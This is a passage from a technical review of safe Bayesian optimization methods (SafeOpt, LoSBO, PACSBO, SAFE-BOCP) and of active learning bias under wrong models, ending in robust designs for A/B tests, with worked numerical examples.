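The multipliers in the published proofs were hard to use because the original formula gives impractically large values and the tighter one requires the largest possible EIG, which is difficult to compute. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest that this is why engineers used constants instead. They knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt that used a theoretically valid multiplier. Published applications used 2, 3 or 4, often with good results.

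An engineer could find a good constant by trial and error, but some of those trials could be unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as used in practice, is cautious but does not enforce a strict safety limit. That may be enough for a robot that can fall over without being damaged.

Their own version, Real-β-SafeOpt, replaces the largest possible EIG with the information from the settings actually tried. For the small noise variances in these tests, its multiplier is

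β = B + (R/√λ)·√(2(G + ln(1/δ))),

where B is the limit on the norm, R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance in the Gaussian process, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and G is the information gained about the curve so far, in nats. A computer can calculate G with the determinant formula used for the engine ramps.

In the main comparisons, R and λ were both 0.01. If the measurements have provided 10 nats of information and δ is 1%, the multiplier is 10 + 0.1 × √(2 × 14.6), or about 10.5, which is about five times the usual multiplier of 2. The norm accounts for 10 of the 10.5.

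This probably also explains the runs that never got started. If the prior standard deviation is 1, one reading at the seed reduces it to about 0.1. The lower edge of the band is then about 1 below the estimate (0.2 with a multiplier of 2), and the seed must clear the threshold by at least that much before SafeOpt can certify any neighbour. Sixteen readings at the seed would cut the gap to about a quarter of its size, but they would use most of the run's 20 measurements.

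### A limit that nobody knows how to find

The theoretical bound is only as reliable as the upper limit assumed for the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary knowledge of a system into such a limit. Some descriptions build the norm from the function's exact values at a finite number of points, but calculating with them gives only lower limits, and engineers have noisy readings instead of exact values.

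For many covariance functions, the norm can also be written as a sum over frequencies that penalises fast variation. This form helps explain the norm but doesn't help estimate its value. For example, the covariance function could be exp(−d²/2λ²), where λ is now the length-scale, and the curve could be a slow wave that repeats every 20 length-scales. Adding a ripple that repeats every length-scale and is one ten-thousandth as high makes the curve's steepest slope only 0.2% steeper but more than doubles the norm. No engineer could rule out such a ripple from experience, and few instruments could detect it.

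Guessing a high limit doesn't solve the problem, because doubling it from 10 to 20 raised the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68%. In practice, nobody knows whether a guess is high either. The covariance function can also be wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt a length-scale four times too long, failures returned. They report that 9.43% of runs failed on the worst function (943 out of 10,000), but that an average of 12.57% failed over all functions. These figures can't both be right, because the average can't be higher than the worst case.

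### Relying on a known rate of change

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy is Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), which removes the Gaussian process from the safety test. It assumes that the engineers know the Lipschitz constant, L, and a limit, E, that the noise never exceeds. After a reading y at setting x, the true value at x is at least y − E, so the value at another setting x′ is at least

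y − E − L·d(x, x′).

If this is at or above the threshold, x′ joins the safe set. Suppose again that the threshold is 0 and L is 2 per step, and that the noise is never more than 0.5. A single reading of 2.5 or more at a safe setting is then enough to add its neighbours to the safe set.

If both limits are right, every test is certain to be safe. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to test next, so a bad model can waste measurements but can't make a test unsafe. Engineers can therefore change the model's length-scale or multiplier freely, even during a run. In the simulations, LoSBO with a multiplier of 2 found better settings than SafeOpt did with the true norm.

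LoSBO had no failures, but the simulations supplied correct limits on the slope and the noise, which make failure mathematically impossible. Fiedler and colleagues did not test what happens when the slope limit is too low, so the results are little evidence about LoSBO's main weakness.

Fiedler and colleagues (2025) suggest deriving the slope limit from physics or detailed simulations, and leave engineers to judge case by case whether it is reliable. This seems realistic for the fuel system, where an engineer may know how fast pressure can rise with the pump signal. Finding a reliable limit is much harder for a controller near the edge of stability. Suppose a controller multiplies any deviation from its target by *a* at each time step. After 100,000 time steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 if *a* is 0.9999 but grows to about 22,000 if *a* is 1.0001. A slope limit that covered this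 jump would permit only tiny changes to the controller.

The noise limit can also be a problem because normally distributed noise has no maximum. Even with a correct limit, a safe setting close to the safety threshold can give a reading below that threshold and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore doubled the noise allowance in their tests, which avoids these false alarms but makes exploration more cautious.

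There is also no proof that LoSBO will find a good setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, although they never saw this happen. Like SafeOpt, it needs a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three variables. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by searching inside the ball of settings that each reading proves safe. The radius of this ball is (y − E − h)/L for a threshold h. Fiedler and colleagues ran the variant on simulated problems with up to ten variables.

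### Estimating the norm from random functions

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but tries to learn it during the run. It generates thousands of random functions that fit the readings so far. Each function is a sum of bumps. Many of the bumps have random positions and heights, and the others sit at the tested settings, with heights chosen so that the function matches the readings. The method can calculate the norm of each function exactly. The limit on the true norm must be at least the functions' average norm plus a margin for sampling error.

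With few readings, the random functions vary widely and have large norms. More readings constrain the functions, and the limit falls. In an example where the true norm was 1, the limit was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, there are few readings, and the random bumps are too low. The 2024 paper also did not prove that the whole optimization run is safe.

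Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) gave such a proof in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. They assumed instead that, given the readings, the true function's norm is an independent draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The computer generates 1,000 functions, sorts their norms, discards almost 80 of the largest and uses the largest that remains as the limit. If the assumption holds, the true norm is below this limit with probability at least 90%. Combined with a 99% confidence bound, this makes the probability that every test in the run is safe at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%. The proof also allows a 1% chance of an unlucky set of random functions.

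An 11% risk of an unsafe test is much higher than the 1% in Fiedler and colleagues' simulations. Tokmak and colleagues could have chosen a stricter figure, but that would have raised the limit on the norm and slowed exploration. They partly offset this caution by estimating separate norms for small regions around the tested settings. A function often varies most sharply where it is unsafe, and there is no need to model those areas if a run never goes there.

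Tokmak and colleagues estimated upper limits on the norms of 200 known functions, and only two of the limits were too low. In one simulated problem with a true norm of 5, their method stayed safe and found the best setting. SafeOpt explored too slowly with an assumed norm of 25 and made unsafe tests with an assumed norm of 1. The new method also stayed safe while improving controllers for six simulated systems, with up to eight variables, and in 30 experiments on a real pendulum.

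But these results can't establish the central assumption, because a real machine's performance curve is not drawn from the computer's random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the true function is fixed, that nobody can sample from whatever natural process produced it, and that the random functions therefore act as a prior. The test with 200 functions doesn't establish the assumption either, because those functions were also sums of randomly placed bumps.

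The choice of bumps has a large effect. In Tokmak and colleagues' experiments, a random function over the whole range had about 500 bumps, with heights drawn evenly from −1 to 1. Its norm could in principle reach 500, which they cite as evidence that the method covers a wide range of functions. But bumps of opposite sign partly cancel, so before any readings a typical norm is only about 13. A true norm of 30 would exceed almost all of the random ones. The engineer still has to guess how many bumps there should be and how high they can be, though no longer the norm itself.

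Tokmak and colleagues reply that SafeOpt also restricts the possible functions in advance and never revises its guess. Their method, PACSBO, can recover from a bad guess. In a 2024 example, they deliberately made the random bumps far too low for a function with a norm of 2. SafeOpt, with a similarly optimistic limit of 0.4, made unsafe tests, while PACSBO raised its estimate and stayed safe. The researchers concede that the formal guarantee means little in such a case.

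### Can safe readings reveal a nearby danger?

Fiedler and colleagues object to estimating a Lipschitz constant from data when safety is at stake, because the measurements needed for the estimate must already be safe. The same objection applies to estimating the norm. If an engineer has tested only gentle settings, the steepest slope seen so far is a lower limit on the true maximum, and the function may become much steeper just beyond the last test. The norm of a curve fitted to the readings also tends to approach the true norm from below, so using it directly would make the early tests too risky.

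The best reply is that an estimate can start too high and come down. The method needs only a few readings to begin, all at settings already known to be safe. At that stage the random functions vary so much that the limit is high and the permitted steps are short. Each new test must satisfy the current limit, and its result helps set the next one. Tokmak and colleagues add that LoSBO has the same difficulty, since engineers usually don't know the Lipschitz constant or the noise limit either.

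This answers the charge of circularity, but the high starting value comes from the random bumps, not from the readings. If the bumps are too gentle, safe readings may correct the estimate in the area already explored, but they can't rule out a sharp drop outside it. Both approaches depend on prior knowledge. An engineer can compare a slope limit with physical experience, while few people have any intuition about the heights of random bumps. Where nobody can give a credible slope limit, the random functions at least make some use of the data.

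Researchers still disagree about which assumption to make. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that engineers have tuned a car's steering controller with a Lipschitz-based method, but calls finding an upper limit on the slope "not trivial". *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes a known Lipschitz constant, partly because estimating it from data can be more intuitive. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows for different kinds of noise but still assumes a known norm.

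Estimates can also be too cautious. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) estimates Lipschitz constants for problems with binary inputs. With little data, the estimates were too high, which slowed the early search. In one configuration, they kept the safe region from ever reaching the true limit.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) uses an estimated norm to calculate an error bound for a curve fitted to 50 points, then checks the bound on a fine grid. This check is possible in a simulation, but on a real machine it would require trying every setting on the grid, most of which nobody has shown to be safe.

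### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No method can guarantee safety without assuming something about untested settings. Fiedler and colleagues state this in their 2025 paper as a basic fact about the problem.

Two machines can behave identically at every setting in the seed even if the first is safe everywhere and the second is unsafe at every setting outside the seed. While a method tests only seed settings, its readings have the same probabilities on both machines, so it is equally likely to leave the seed on either machine. On the second machine, leaving the seed means making an unsafe test. If the method must avoid unsafe tests with probability at least 99% on every possible machine, it can leave the seed in at most 1% of runs, even on the machine that is safe everywhere.

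More readings at the seed don't help, because the two machines agree there. A limit on the slope, the norm or the distribution of possible functions helps because it rules out the second machine or makes it improbable. An engineer who accepts none of these limits has to stay at the seed or tolerate some unsafe tests.

### Accepting a limited number of failures

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, a method that tolerates some unsafe tests. It needs a seed but assumes nothing about the shape of the safety function. The user sets the largest acceptable share of unsafe tests. Online conformal prediction, a technique for correcting uncertainty estimates as results arrive, then adjusts the multiplier after each test.

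The method keeps a running score, Δ. After each test, Δ changes by η(e − a), where e is 1 if the test was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η sets the speed of adjustment, and a is slightly below the permitted share. If Δ is 0 or less, the multiplier is 0 and the method uses the Gaussian process's best estimate without a margin for uncertainty. If Δ is between 0 and 1, the multiplier is set so that a normal distribution would have a proportion Δ of its probability inside the band. If Δ is 1 or more, the multiplier is infinite and only seed settings qualify.

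Suppose a run has 50 tests, of which at most 30% may be unsafe, η is 2 and Δ starts at 0. The formula for a then gives 0.276. If the first test is unsafe, Δ rises to 1.45 and the next test must come from the seed. That test is safe, so Δ falls to 0.90 and the multiplier becomes 1.64. Another safe test lowers the multiplier to 0.45, and one more brings it back to 0.

The safety guarantee follows from a limit on Δ. An unsafe test can happen only while Δ is below 1, so Δ always stays below 1 + η(1 − a), which is 2.45 in this example. Too many unsafe tests would push Δ past that limit, so at most 14 can occur, one fewer than the permitted 15, however wrong the Gaussian process is.

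If the safety readings are noisy, the method also counts a test as unsafe when its reading is above the limit by less than a small margin. The user has to know how often large noise values occur, or estimate this from noise samples. For 25 tests, normal noise and a 90% guarantee, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations. Seed settings closer to the limit than that will often cause false alarms, which hinder the method.

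Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on simulated functions, using a Gaussian process whose length-scale was three times too long. SafeOpt aims for no unsafe tests, but for part of the run more than 30% of its tests so far had been unsafe. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its limit of 30% unsafe tests throughout. It reached 97.5% of the best possible value by the 20th test, while SafeOpt reached 94.5% by the 25th. With the right model and a valid bound on the norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe tests and performed almost as well as SAFE-BOCP.

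They also tested both methods on film recommendations, where a film counted as unsafe if the user rated it below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt recommended some unsafe films, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe films within each chosen limit. In a simulated chemical reactor, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, while SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large enough to make the method very cautious.

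A limit on the share of failures works well for film recommendations, because a disappointed viewer can watch something else, but much less well for a quadrotor, because the method learns to be careful by failing and the first failure may destroy the vehicle. The limit also counts a setting that misses the threshold slightly the same as one that misses it disastrously. If the limit allows less than one failure per run, the argument about the two machines applies again and the method can't safely leave the seed.

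The guarantee covers the tests but not the setting that SAFE-BOCP recommends at the end. After several safe tests the multiplier may be 0, and the final safe set then includes settings that have no more than a 50% chance of being safe under the Gaussian process. An engineer who plans to use the recommended setting for years would need separate evidence that it is safe.

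## Fitting a straight line to a curved relation

The Gaussian processes in the tuning experiments could follow almost any smooth curve, given enough readings. Many experimenters prefer a simpler model with one or two meaningful parameters, such as a straight line whose slope measures a sensitivity. If the true relation is curved, no line can match it exactly, but data from the whole range would lead to the best available line. An experimenter who chooses data by EIG may not find that line, because the incorrect straight-line model also determines which measurements look informative.

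Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, introduce the problem with a parabola and a line through the origin. Suppose the true relation is y = x² for x from 0 to 1, and the experimenter will later use the model equally often across that range. The model is y = βx plus normal noise with a known standard deviation, σ, of 0.1. The prior for the slope β is normal, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Measured against the true curve, a line with slope β has a mean squared error of

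∫₀¹ (x² − βx)² dx = 1/5 − β/2 + β²/3.

This is smallest at β = 0.75, where it equals 0.0125. Readings spread evenly from 0 to 1 lead to this slope.

The EIG of a reading at x is ½ log(1 + v·x²/σ²), where v is the current variance of the slope. It rises with x because a change in slope moves the line more at larger x, while the noise is the same everywhere. For the first reading, the EIG is 3.33 bits at x = 1 and 2.35 bits at x = 0.5. A first reading at x = 1 cuts v from 1 to about 0.01, but x = 1 still has the highest EIG after any number of readings. The readings there average 1, so the estimated slope tends to 1 and the error to 0.0333.

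| Position of the 25 readings | Estimated slope | Standard deviation of the slope under the model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.0125 |
| All at x = 1, as the EIG recommends | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.0333 |

The second experiment went better if judged by the model's own uncertainty. But the readings at x = 1 scatter around the fitted line exactly as the model predicts, so no test of fit can detect the error. More readings at x = 1 would only make the experimenter more confident that the slope is 1. With evenly spread readings, the experimenter could see that the line runs too high in the middle and too low at the end.

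### Why surprising results do not redirect the search

After a reading at x, the new variance of the slope satisfies 1/v′ = 1/v + x²/σ², which does not depend on the outcome y. If the first reading had been 5 instead of 1, the estimated slope would have been much larger, but the variance would have been the same and the next reading would still have been at x = 1. Sloman and colleagues point out that the variance is independent of the outcomes in any model that is linear in its parameters and has known noise, including polynomials. The experimenter could therefore list every design in advance, as with a Gaussian process whose settings are fixed.

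Adding an intercept to the model does not help. The EIG is always highest at one end of the range, so the readings go to x = 0 and x = 1, and the fitted line is again y = x. Evenly spread readings would give y = x − 1/6, which has a sixth of the error. Only adding an x² term makes the model correct, and readings near the two ends and the middle are then enough to recover the curve.

### Active learning bias in simulations

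Sloman and colleagues say active learning bias occurs when a model trained on adaptively chosen data has a higher expected loss than the best-fitting model of the same kind, on the inputs where the experimenter will use the model. They focus on the bias that remains after many measurements and express it as a proportion of the best model's loss. With squared error as the loss, the bias in the straight-line example is 0.0333/0.0125 − 1, or 167%.

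The main simulations in "Safe decision-making through Bayesian optimal experimental design" used random quadratic relations over inputs from 0 to 100, with a noise standard deviation of 100. In each of 1,000 experiments, the researchers took 100 measurements, choosing the inputs either at random or by expected information gain (EIG), and fitted a polynomial. They then scored its predictions on 100 new random observations by the negative log-likelihood, a loss that is high when the model gives the observations low probability. With a quadratic or cubic model, both of which can represent the true relation, EIG reduced the loss faster than random choice, and both methods approached the same final loss. With a straight line, EIG ended with a higher loss than random choice.

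Sloman and colleagues found that bias rose with misspecification, which they measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the best-fitting model from the truth. This held both for lines fitted to quadratic relations and for quadratics fitted to cubic ones. The designs were the same however wrong the model was, so the same unrepresentative data caused more bias as misspecification grew. If the true curve lay halfway between y = x² and y = x, for instance, readings at x = 1 would still give a slope of 1, but the gap between the errors of the two lines would be a quarter as large. The researchers had expected a worse model to lead to worse measurements, but that can't explain the increase here.

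Raising the noise level assumed in the model reduced the bias. When the model's noise standard deviation was 1,000 instead of 100, measurements chosen by EIG did about as well as random ones, and the largest misspecification fell from 4.44 to 1.85. The higher noise level also changed the designs slightly, so Sloman and colleagues repeated the test with the old designs. The improvement was nearly identical, which shows that almost all of it came from the model's wider predictions.

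This remedy makes a model less overconfident without necessarily making it more accurate. In the straight-line example, using a slope of 1 instead of 0.75 lowers the log-likelihood by 1.04 nats per prediction if the assumed noise standard deviation is 0.1, but by only 0.01 nats if it is 1. The two lines and their squared errors are the same in both cases. Wider predictions still make a safety test more cautious, but Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that they let the experimenter conclude less from the same data.

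### When the answers can change the next question

In other models, each result does affect the next design. Sloman and colleagues tested one by simulating people who either accept a gamble or decline it and get nothing. The experimenter chose from 200 random gambles, each with a probability p of winning G and otherwise a loss of L. The model was a simple version of expected utility theory, which values a gamble at

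V = p·G^α − (1 − p)·L^α,

where α is the unknown parameter. The probability of accepting is 1/(1 + e^(−εV)), where ε describes how closely choices follow values.

The simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, a better description of how people make such choices. This theory distorts the probabilities and multiplies losses by a factor, here between 1 and 2. For an even chance of winning or losing $10, expected utility theory gives V = 0 for every α, so the model predicts acceptance half the time. A person who weighs losses one and a half times as heavily as gains accepts less often, and no value of α can reproduce that.

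In 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each, adaptive questions led to systematically higher loss than random ones. When the simulated people did follow expected utility theory, both methods approached the lowest possible loss, and adaptive questions did so faster. Adapting to the answers therefore didn't prevent the higher loss under misspecification, probably because the wrong model still determined which questions looked informative. Bias generally increased with misspecification, though less consistently than with the polynomials. Lowering the model's ε from 1 to 0.1, which cut its predicted acceptance rate for a gamble worth 2 from 88% to 55%, again reduced the bias.

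Such errors can matter when psychologists use adaptive questions to measure traits like impulsivity. Sloman and colleagues warn that a biased estimate could lead to a poor treatment recommendation.

### A safety limit can have the same effect

Sloman and colleagues saw the same pattern with polynomials when they restricted the inputs in other ways, for example to part of the range. A safety constraint also restricts the inputs. Suppose y is a pressure that must stay below 0.6, and engineers take their first 25 readings only at inputs up to 0.5, which they know to be safe. Maximizing the EIG places all 25 readings at x = 0.5, where the pressure averages 0.25, so the estimated slope is about 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The model then predicts a pressure of about 0.5 at x = 1, with a 99% probability that it is below the limit. Since x = 1 is also the most informative input, the engineers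 measure there next, but the true pressure there is 1, which exceeds the limit.

Gradual expansion would have avoided this. If the engineers had updated the safe set after every reading, the next input would have been about 0.64, and the higher pressure measured there would have made the fitted line steeper. If each reading had equaled its average value, the run would have approached the true boundary at x = 0.77 without crossing it. The straight-line model would have been just as wrong, but each reading would have tested it slightly beyond the previous ones. This protection depends on the pressure rising gradually, as it did in the fuel system.

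### Splitting the error into three parts

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse what else determines the error of a wrong model. Let f\* be the true function, f̄ the best function the model allows, and f̂ the function learned from the data. The mean squared error of f̂ is

average of (f̄ − f\*)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄),

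where the averages are over the inputs on which the experimenter will use the model.

The first part is the misspecification error, which no choice of data can change. The second is the estimation error, the distance between the learned function and the best available one. The third, error amplification, is positive when the two errors tend to be in the same direction and negative when they tend to cancel. For the line with slope 1, the parts are 0.0125, 0.0208 and 0.

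The third part is zero because the remaining errors of the best line are uncorrelated with x, so changing the slope doesn't add to or offset them on average. This is true of linear models in general, but not of others. Suppose the model allows only two slopes, 0.6 and 1. The best is 0.6, with an error of 0.02. If the data lead to a slope of 1, the estimation error is 0.0533, but the amplification is −0.04, because the line with slope 0.6 is much too low near x = 1 and the steeper line corrects that. The total is again 0.0333. Cancellation can't bring the total below 0.02, because by definition no function the model allows has a smaller error than the best one.

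Tang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error. It includes a multiplier, the largest ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in the training data, so unrepresentative data can magnify even a small misspecification. The bound requires every input to have some chance of appearing in the training data. It does not apply to the straight-line example, because choosing inputs by EIG selects only x = 1.

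### R-IDeA

Tang and colleagues' remedy is a new rule for choosing measurements, called R-IDeA, for "representative, informative and de-amplifying". It selects the design x with the highest value of

EIG(x) × (1 − λ·D′/D) × S((|f̂(x) − g(x)| − τ)/κ).

D measures how much the inputs chosen so far differ from those on which the model will be used, and D′ is the same measure with x added. The setting λ determines how much representativeness matters. If λ is 1, an input that halves the difference scores half its EIG, and one that leaves the difference unchanged scores zero. After a run of readings at x = 1 in the straight-line example, another reading there would leave the difference unchanged, so the rule would choose a different input.

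The last factor favours inputs where the current prediction, f̂, is probably far from the best available one. The best function is unknown, so the computer trains a substitute, g, to fit the data so far while differing from f̂ by at least τ. S is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the disagreement between f̂ and g grows, and κ sets how gradually it rises.

This factor is better regarded as a rule of thumb than as a proven correction, because a large disagreement does not determine the signs of the errors. Suppose the truth is 0, the best available prediction is 1 and the current prediction is −10. The predictions disagree widely, but their errors have opposite signs, a case that Tang and colleagues overlook in their proof. Measuring there is still sensible, since the current prediction is badly wrong.

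Tang and colleagues tested the rule on three problems:

- The first was to fit a line to a quadratic relation with ten measurements.
- The second was to locate two signal sources with 30 measurements, using a model that assumed the wrong source strength and background level.
- The third was to choose ten blood-sampling times after a dose of a drug, using a model with two absorption pathways when the simulated body had one.

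With suitable settings, R-IDeA had the lowest error on all three problems, ahead of random measurements, the ordinary EIG and a version without the last factor. In the second and third problems, its data were the least representative of any method's, so representativeness can't fully explain its advantage.

R-IDeA's performance depended heavily on its settings. With λ at 1, it did better than random measurements in the drug problem but worse in the source problem. With λ at 0.25, it did worse than random measurements in the drug problem. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of settings to future work. This is a serious gap, because an experimenter with a wrong model and ten blood samples has no obvious way to find a good value in advance.

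The rule also requires the experimenter to know where the model will be used. In the tests this was a uniform distribution over a known range, but in practice it may be uncertain or change. If the experimenter in the straight-line example needed predictions only for x between 0.9 and 1, the best slope would be 0.95. Always measuring at x = 1 would then give a slope much closer to 0.95 than spreading the readings evenly from 0 to 1.

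Other proposals change the measure of information. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* uses the worst case among alternative models, and *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses a generalised (Gibbs) posterior.

### When a wrong model still chooses useful data

Actively chosen data can do as well as random data, or better, even if the model is wrong. This can happen in classification, where the experimenter may care only about which side of a boundary an input falls on. Uncertainty sampling, a popular method, requests labels for the inputs the classifier is least sure about, which lie near its boundary. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, explain why this sometimes gives a better classifier than training on all the data. Standard training minimises a smooth penalty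 that also counts points far from the boundary, while uncertainty sampling tends to reduce the number of misclassified points directly. But a bad starting point may lead to a worse classifier.

Uncertainty sampling also works better when the model is nearly right. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (2018) compared how many labels random and uncertainty sampling needed to reach the same accuracy. When a classifier trained on all the data had an error below 10%, random sampling needed at least three times as many labels as uncertainty sampling.

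*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) formalizes this condition. It proves an error guarantee for active classification with a wrong model, provided the model can approximate the true probabilities everywhere to within the desired accuracy. The method discards candidate functions more cautiously than usual so that it keeps the best approximation. If x² were the probability of a positive label, the closest line through the origin would be off by up to 0.17, and the guarantee would not apply if the desired accuracy were finer than that.

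Very flexible models can even benefit from the bias. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) corrected it by weighting each chosen data point more heavily if the selection rule was unlikely to choose it. The weights improved linear regression but slightly worsened a neural network with about 80,000 parameters trained to recognise handwritten digits. Such a network tends to overfit, which makes its training error misleadingly low. Active learning selects unusually hard examples, which makes that error too high, so the two effects partly cancel. These results compare weighted with unweighted training on actively chosen data, so they don't show that active data are better than random data.

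Weights can't correct the fit if the experimenter always measures at x = 1, because they require every input to have some chance of selection. Suppose instead that the possible inputs are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the experimenter measures at 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the ten inputs at random. Without weights the slope tends to 0.99, and with weights it tends to 0.79, the best value for these inputs. But only about two of the first 25 readings would come from inputs below 1, and each would count 91 times as much as a reading at 1, so the weighted estimate would be right on average but very noisy.

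*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) addresses this noise in surveys. A model predicts everyone's answer, the pollster interviews each person with a known probability, and the interviewees' answers are used to correct the average prediction. Suppose the model predicts 0, for disapproval, for someone who would answer 1, and the pollster interviews that person with probability 0.1. The correction is 10 if the interview happens and 0 otherwise, so on average it equals the error of 1. The final estimate is therefore unbiased even if the model is wrong.

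However, the estimate becomes very noisy if the model is confident where it is wrong, because the pollster rarely interviews the people whose answers would correct it. On data from a survey after the 2020 US election, with a model trained on few examples, choosing people by the model's uncertainty gave less accurate estimates than choosing them uniformly at random. A mixture of the two sets of sampling probabilities, tuned to allow for bad uncertainty estimates, was more accurate than both. In large samples, and with a good estimate of where the model goes wrong, the best mixture is never worse than either method alone.

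*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to quantities that compare people or items with one another, such as the Gini index of inequality. The basic estimate is again unbiased, no matter how poor the model's predictions are. On real datasets, the method gave substantially more precise estimates than the methods they compared it with.

These corrections work for surveys because the pollster can interview anybody. Under a safety constraint, some inputs can never be selected, and no weighting can make up for readings that the engineers never took. They can still choose some measurements inside the safe set at random with known probabilities and correct the fit there, but their predictions outside it depend entirely on the model.

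## Designing an A/B test with a model that may be wrong

Reweighting can correct an estimate after a wrong model has helped choose the data. Several research groups have instead changed the score used to rank experiments, so that the choice of experiment depends less on the model. Their methods are easy to compare in an A/B test because the experimenter chooses only one number.

In an A/B test, one group of people gets version A of something, another gets version B, and the experimenter counts how many in each group respond, for example by buying a product. The unknown quantities are the two response rates. With 100 subjects, the design x is the number who get A, and the rest get B.

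In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Hany Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated such tests with a model that was wrong in a common way. The model treated the subjects in each group as independent, like tosses of a coin. In the simulation, the whole group's rate could also drift away from its long-run value θ, as it might in an unusual week. The share of n subjects who respond then has variance

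θ(1 − θ) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)/(κ + 1)],

where a smaller κ means more drift. The model includes only the 1/n. Suppose κ is 19. Then 59 subjects tell the experimenter as much as 15 independent ones, 100 subjects as much as 17, and no number of subjects is worth more than 20. An ordinary Bayesian who counts all 59 in full will be far too confident.

### A game against nature

Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the choice of design as a game. The experimenter chooses a design, and an imaginary opponent, called nature in game theory, chooses the true joint distribution of θ and y to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The experimenter looks for the design that is most informative in the worst case, which is the "maximin" of the title.

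If nature could choose any distribution q, it would make the outcome independent of θ, and every experiment would be useless. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the model's distribution, p, may therefore be at most ρ. A larger ρ means less trust in the model.

If the experimenter knew q, the experiment would be worth the average of log q(θ | y) − log p(θ) under q. To find the worst q, replace the limit ρ with a price β for each nat of divergence. Nature then minimises

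value of the experiment under q + β × divergence of q from p.

The solution is a compromise between the model and a world in which the outcome reveals nothing about θ:

q(θ, y) ∝ [p(θ) ν(y)]^(1−α) × [p(θ) p(y | θ, x)]^α, with α = β/(1 + β).

Here ν(y) is a distribution of outcomes that does not depend on θ, and nature chooses that too. For a given outcome, q implies the belief update

posterior ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ, x)^α.

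This is Bayes' rule with the likelihood raised to a power α between 0 and 1. In the A/B test, each subject then counts as a fraction α of a subject.

Substituting q back into nature's problem gives the worst-case score,

I_α(x) = α/(α − 1) × log Σ_y [average over the prior of p(y | θ, x)^α]^(1/α).

Information theorists call this Sibson's α-mutual information. It approaches the EIG as α approaches 1, and zero as α approaches 0. When α is close to 1,

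I_α ≈ EIG − (1 − α)/2 × variance of [log p(θ | y, x) − log p(θ)],

with everything in nats. The score therefore penalises designs whose information gain varies a lot.

For example, suppose the engineer considering eight equally likely breaking loads can take an X-ray that shows the exact breaking load with probability 0.4 and otherwise shows nothing. The X-ray yields either 3 bits or none, so its EIG is 1.2 bits. The worst-case score is 1.12 bits at α = 0.9 (the approximation gives 1.13) and 0.62 bits at α = 0.5.

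The limit on divergence rules out some errors. The divergence is infinite if q gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the model, so nature can't choose a q in which a machine with a breaking load of 7 fails at load 4. But a real machine that starts with a breaking load of 7 can fail at load 4 if each test weakens it.

The new score doesn't remove active learning bias either. For normally distributed noise, raising the likelihood to the power α amounts to dividing the noise variance by α, so the score of a first reading in the straight-line example becomes ½ log(1 + α·v·x²/σ²). This is still highest at x = 1 for every α.

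### Everyone in one group

Abdulsamad and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated A/B tests for each of eight values of α. The table gives most of their results.

| α | Subjects given A | Subjects given B | Average error of the estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary method) | 41 | 59 | 0.106 |
| 0.527 | 33 | 67 | 0.091 |
| 0.278 | 18 | 82 | 0.075 |
| 0.147 | 0 | 100 | 0.071 |
| 0.077 | 0 | 100 | 0.072 |
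| 0.022 | 0 | 100 | 0.098 |
| 0.011 | 0 | 100 | 0.120 |

The best result came at α = 0.147, where the design gives everyone version B.

The paper does not state the priors, but a simple rule reproduces these splits. Suppose the experimenter already knows more about A, by an amount worth 18 subjects. In a normal approximation, the best design equalizes what the experimenter will know about the two rates, so at α = 1, B gets 18 more subjects than A. At α = 0.278 each new subject counts for less, so B needs 18/0.278, or about 65, more than A. At α = 0.147 B would need about 122 more, but there are only 100 subjects, so all of them go to B.

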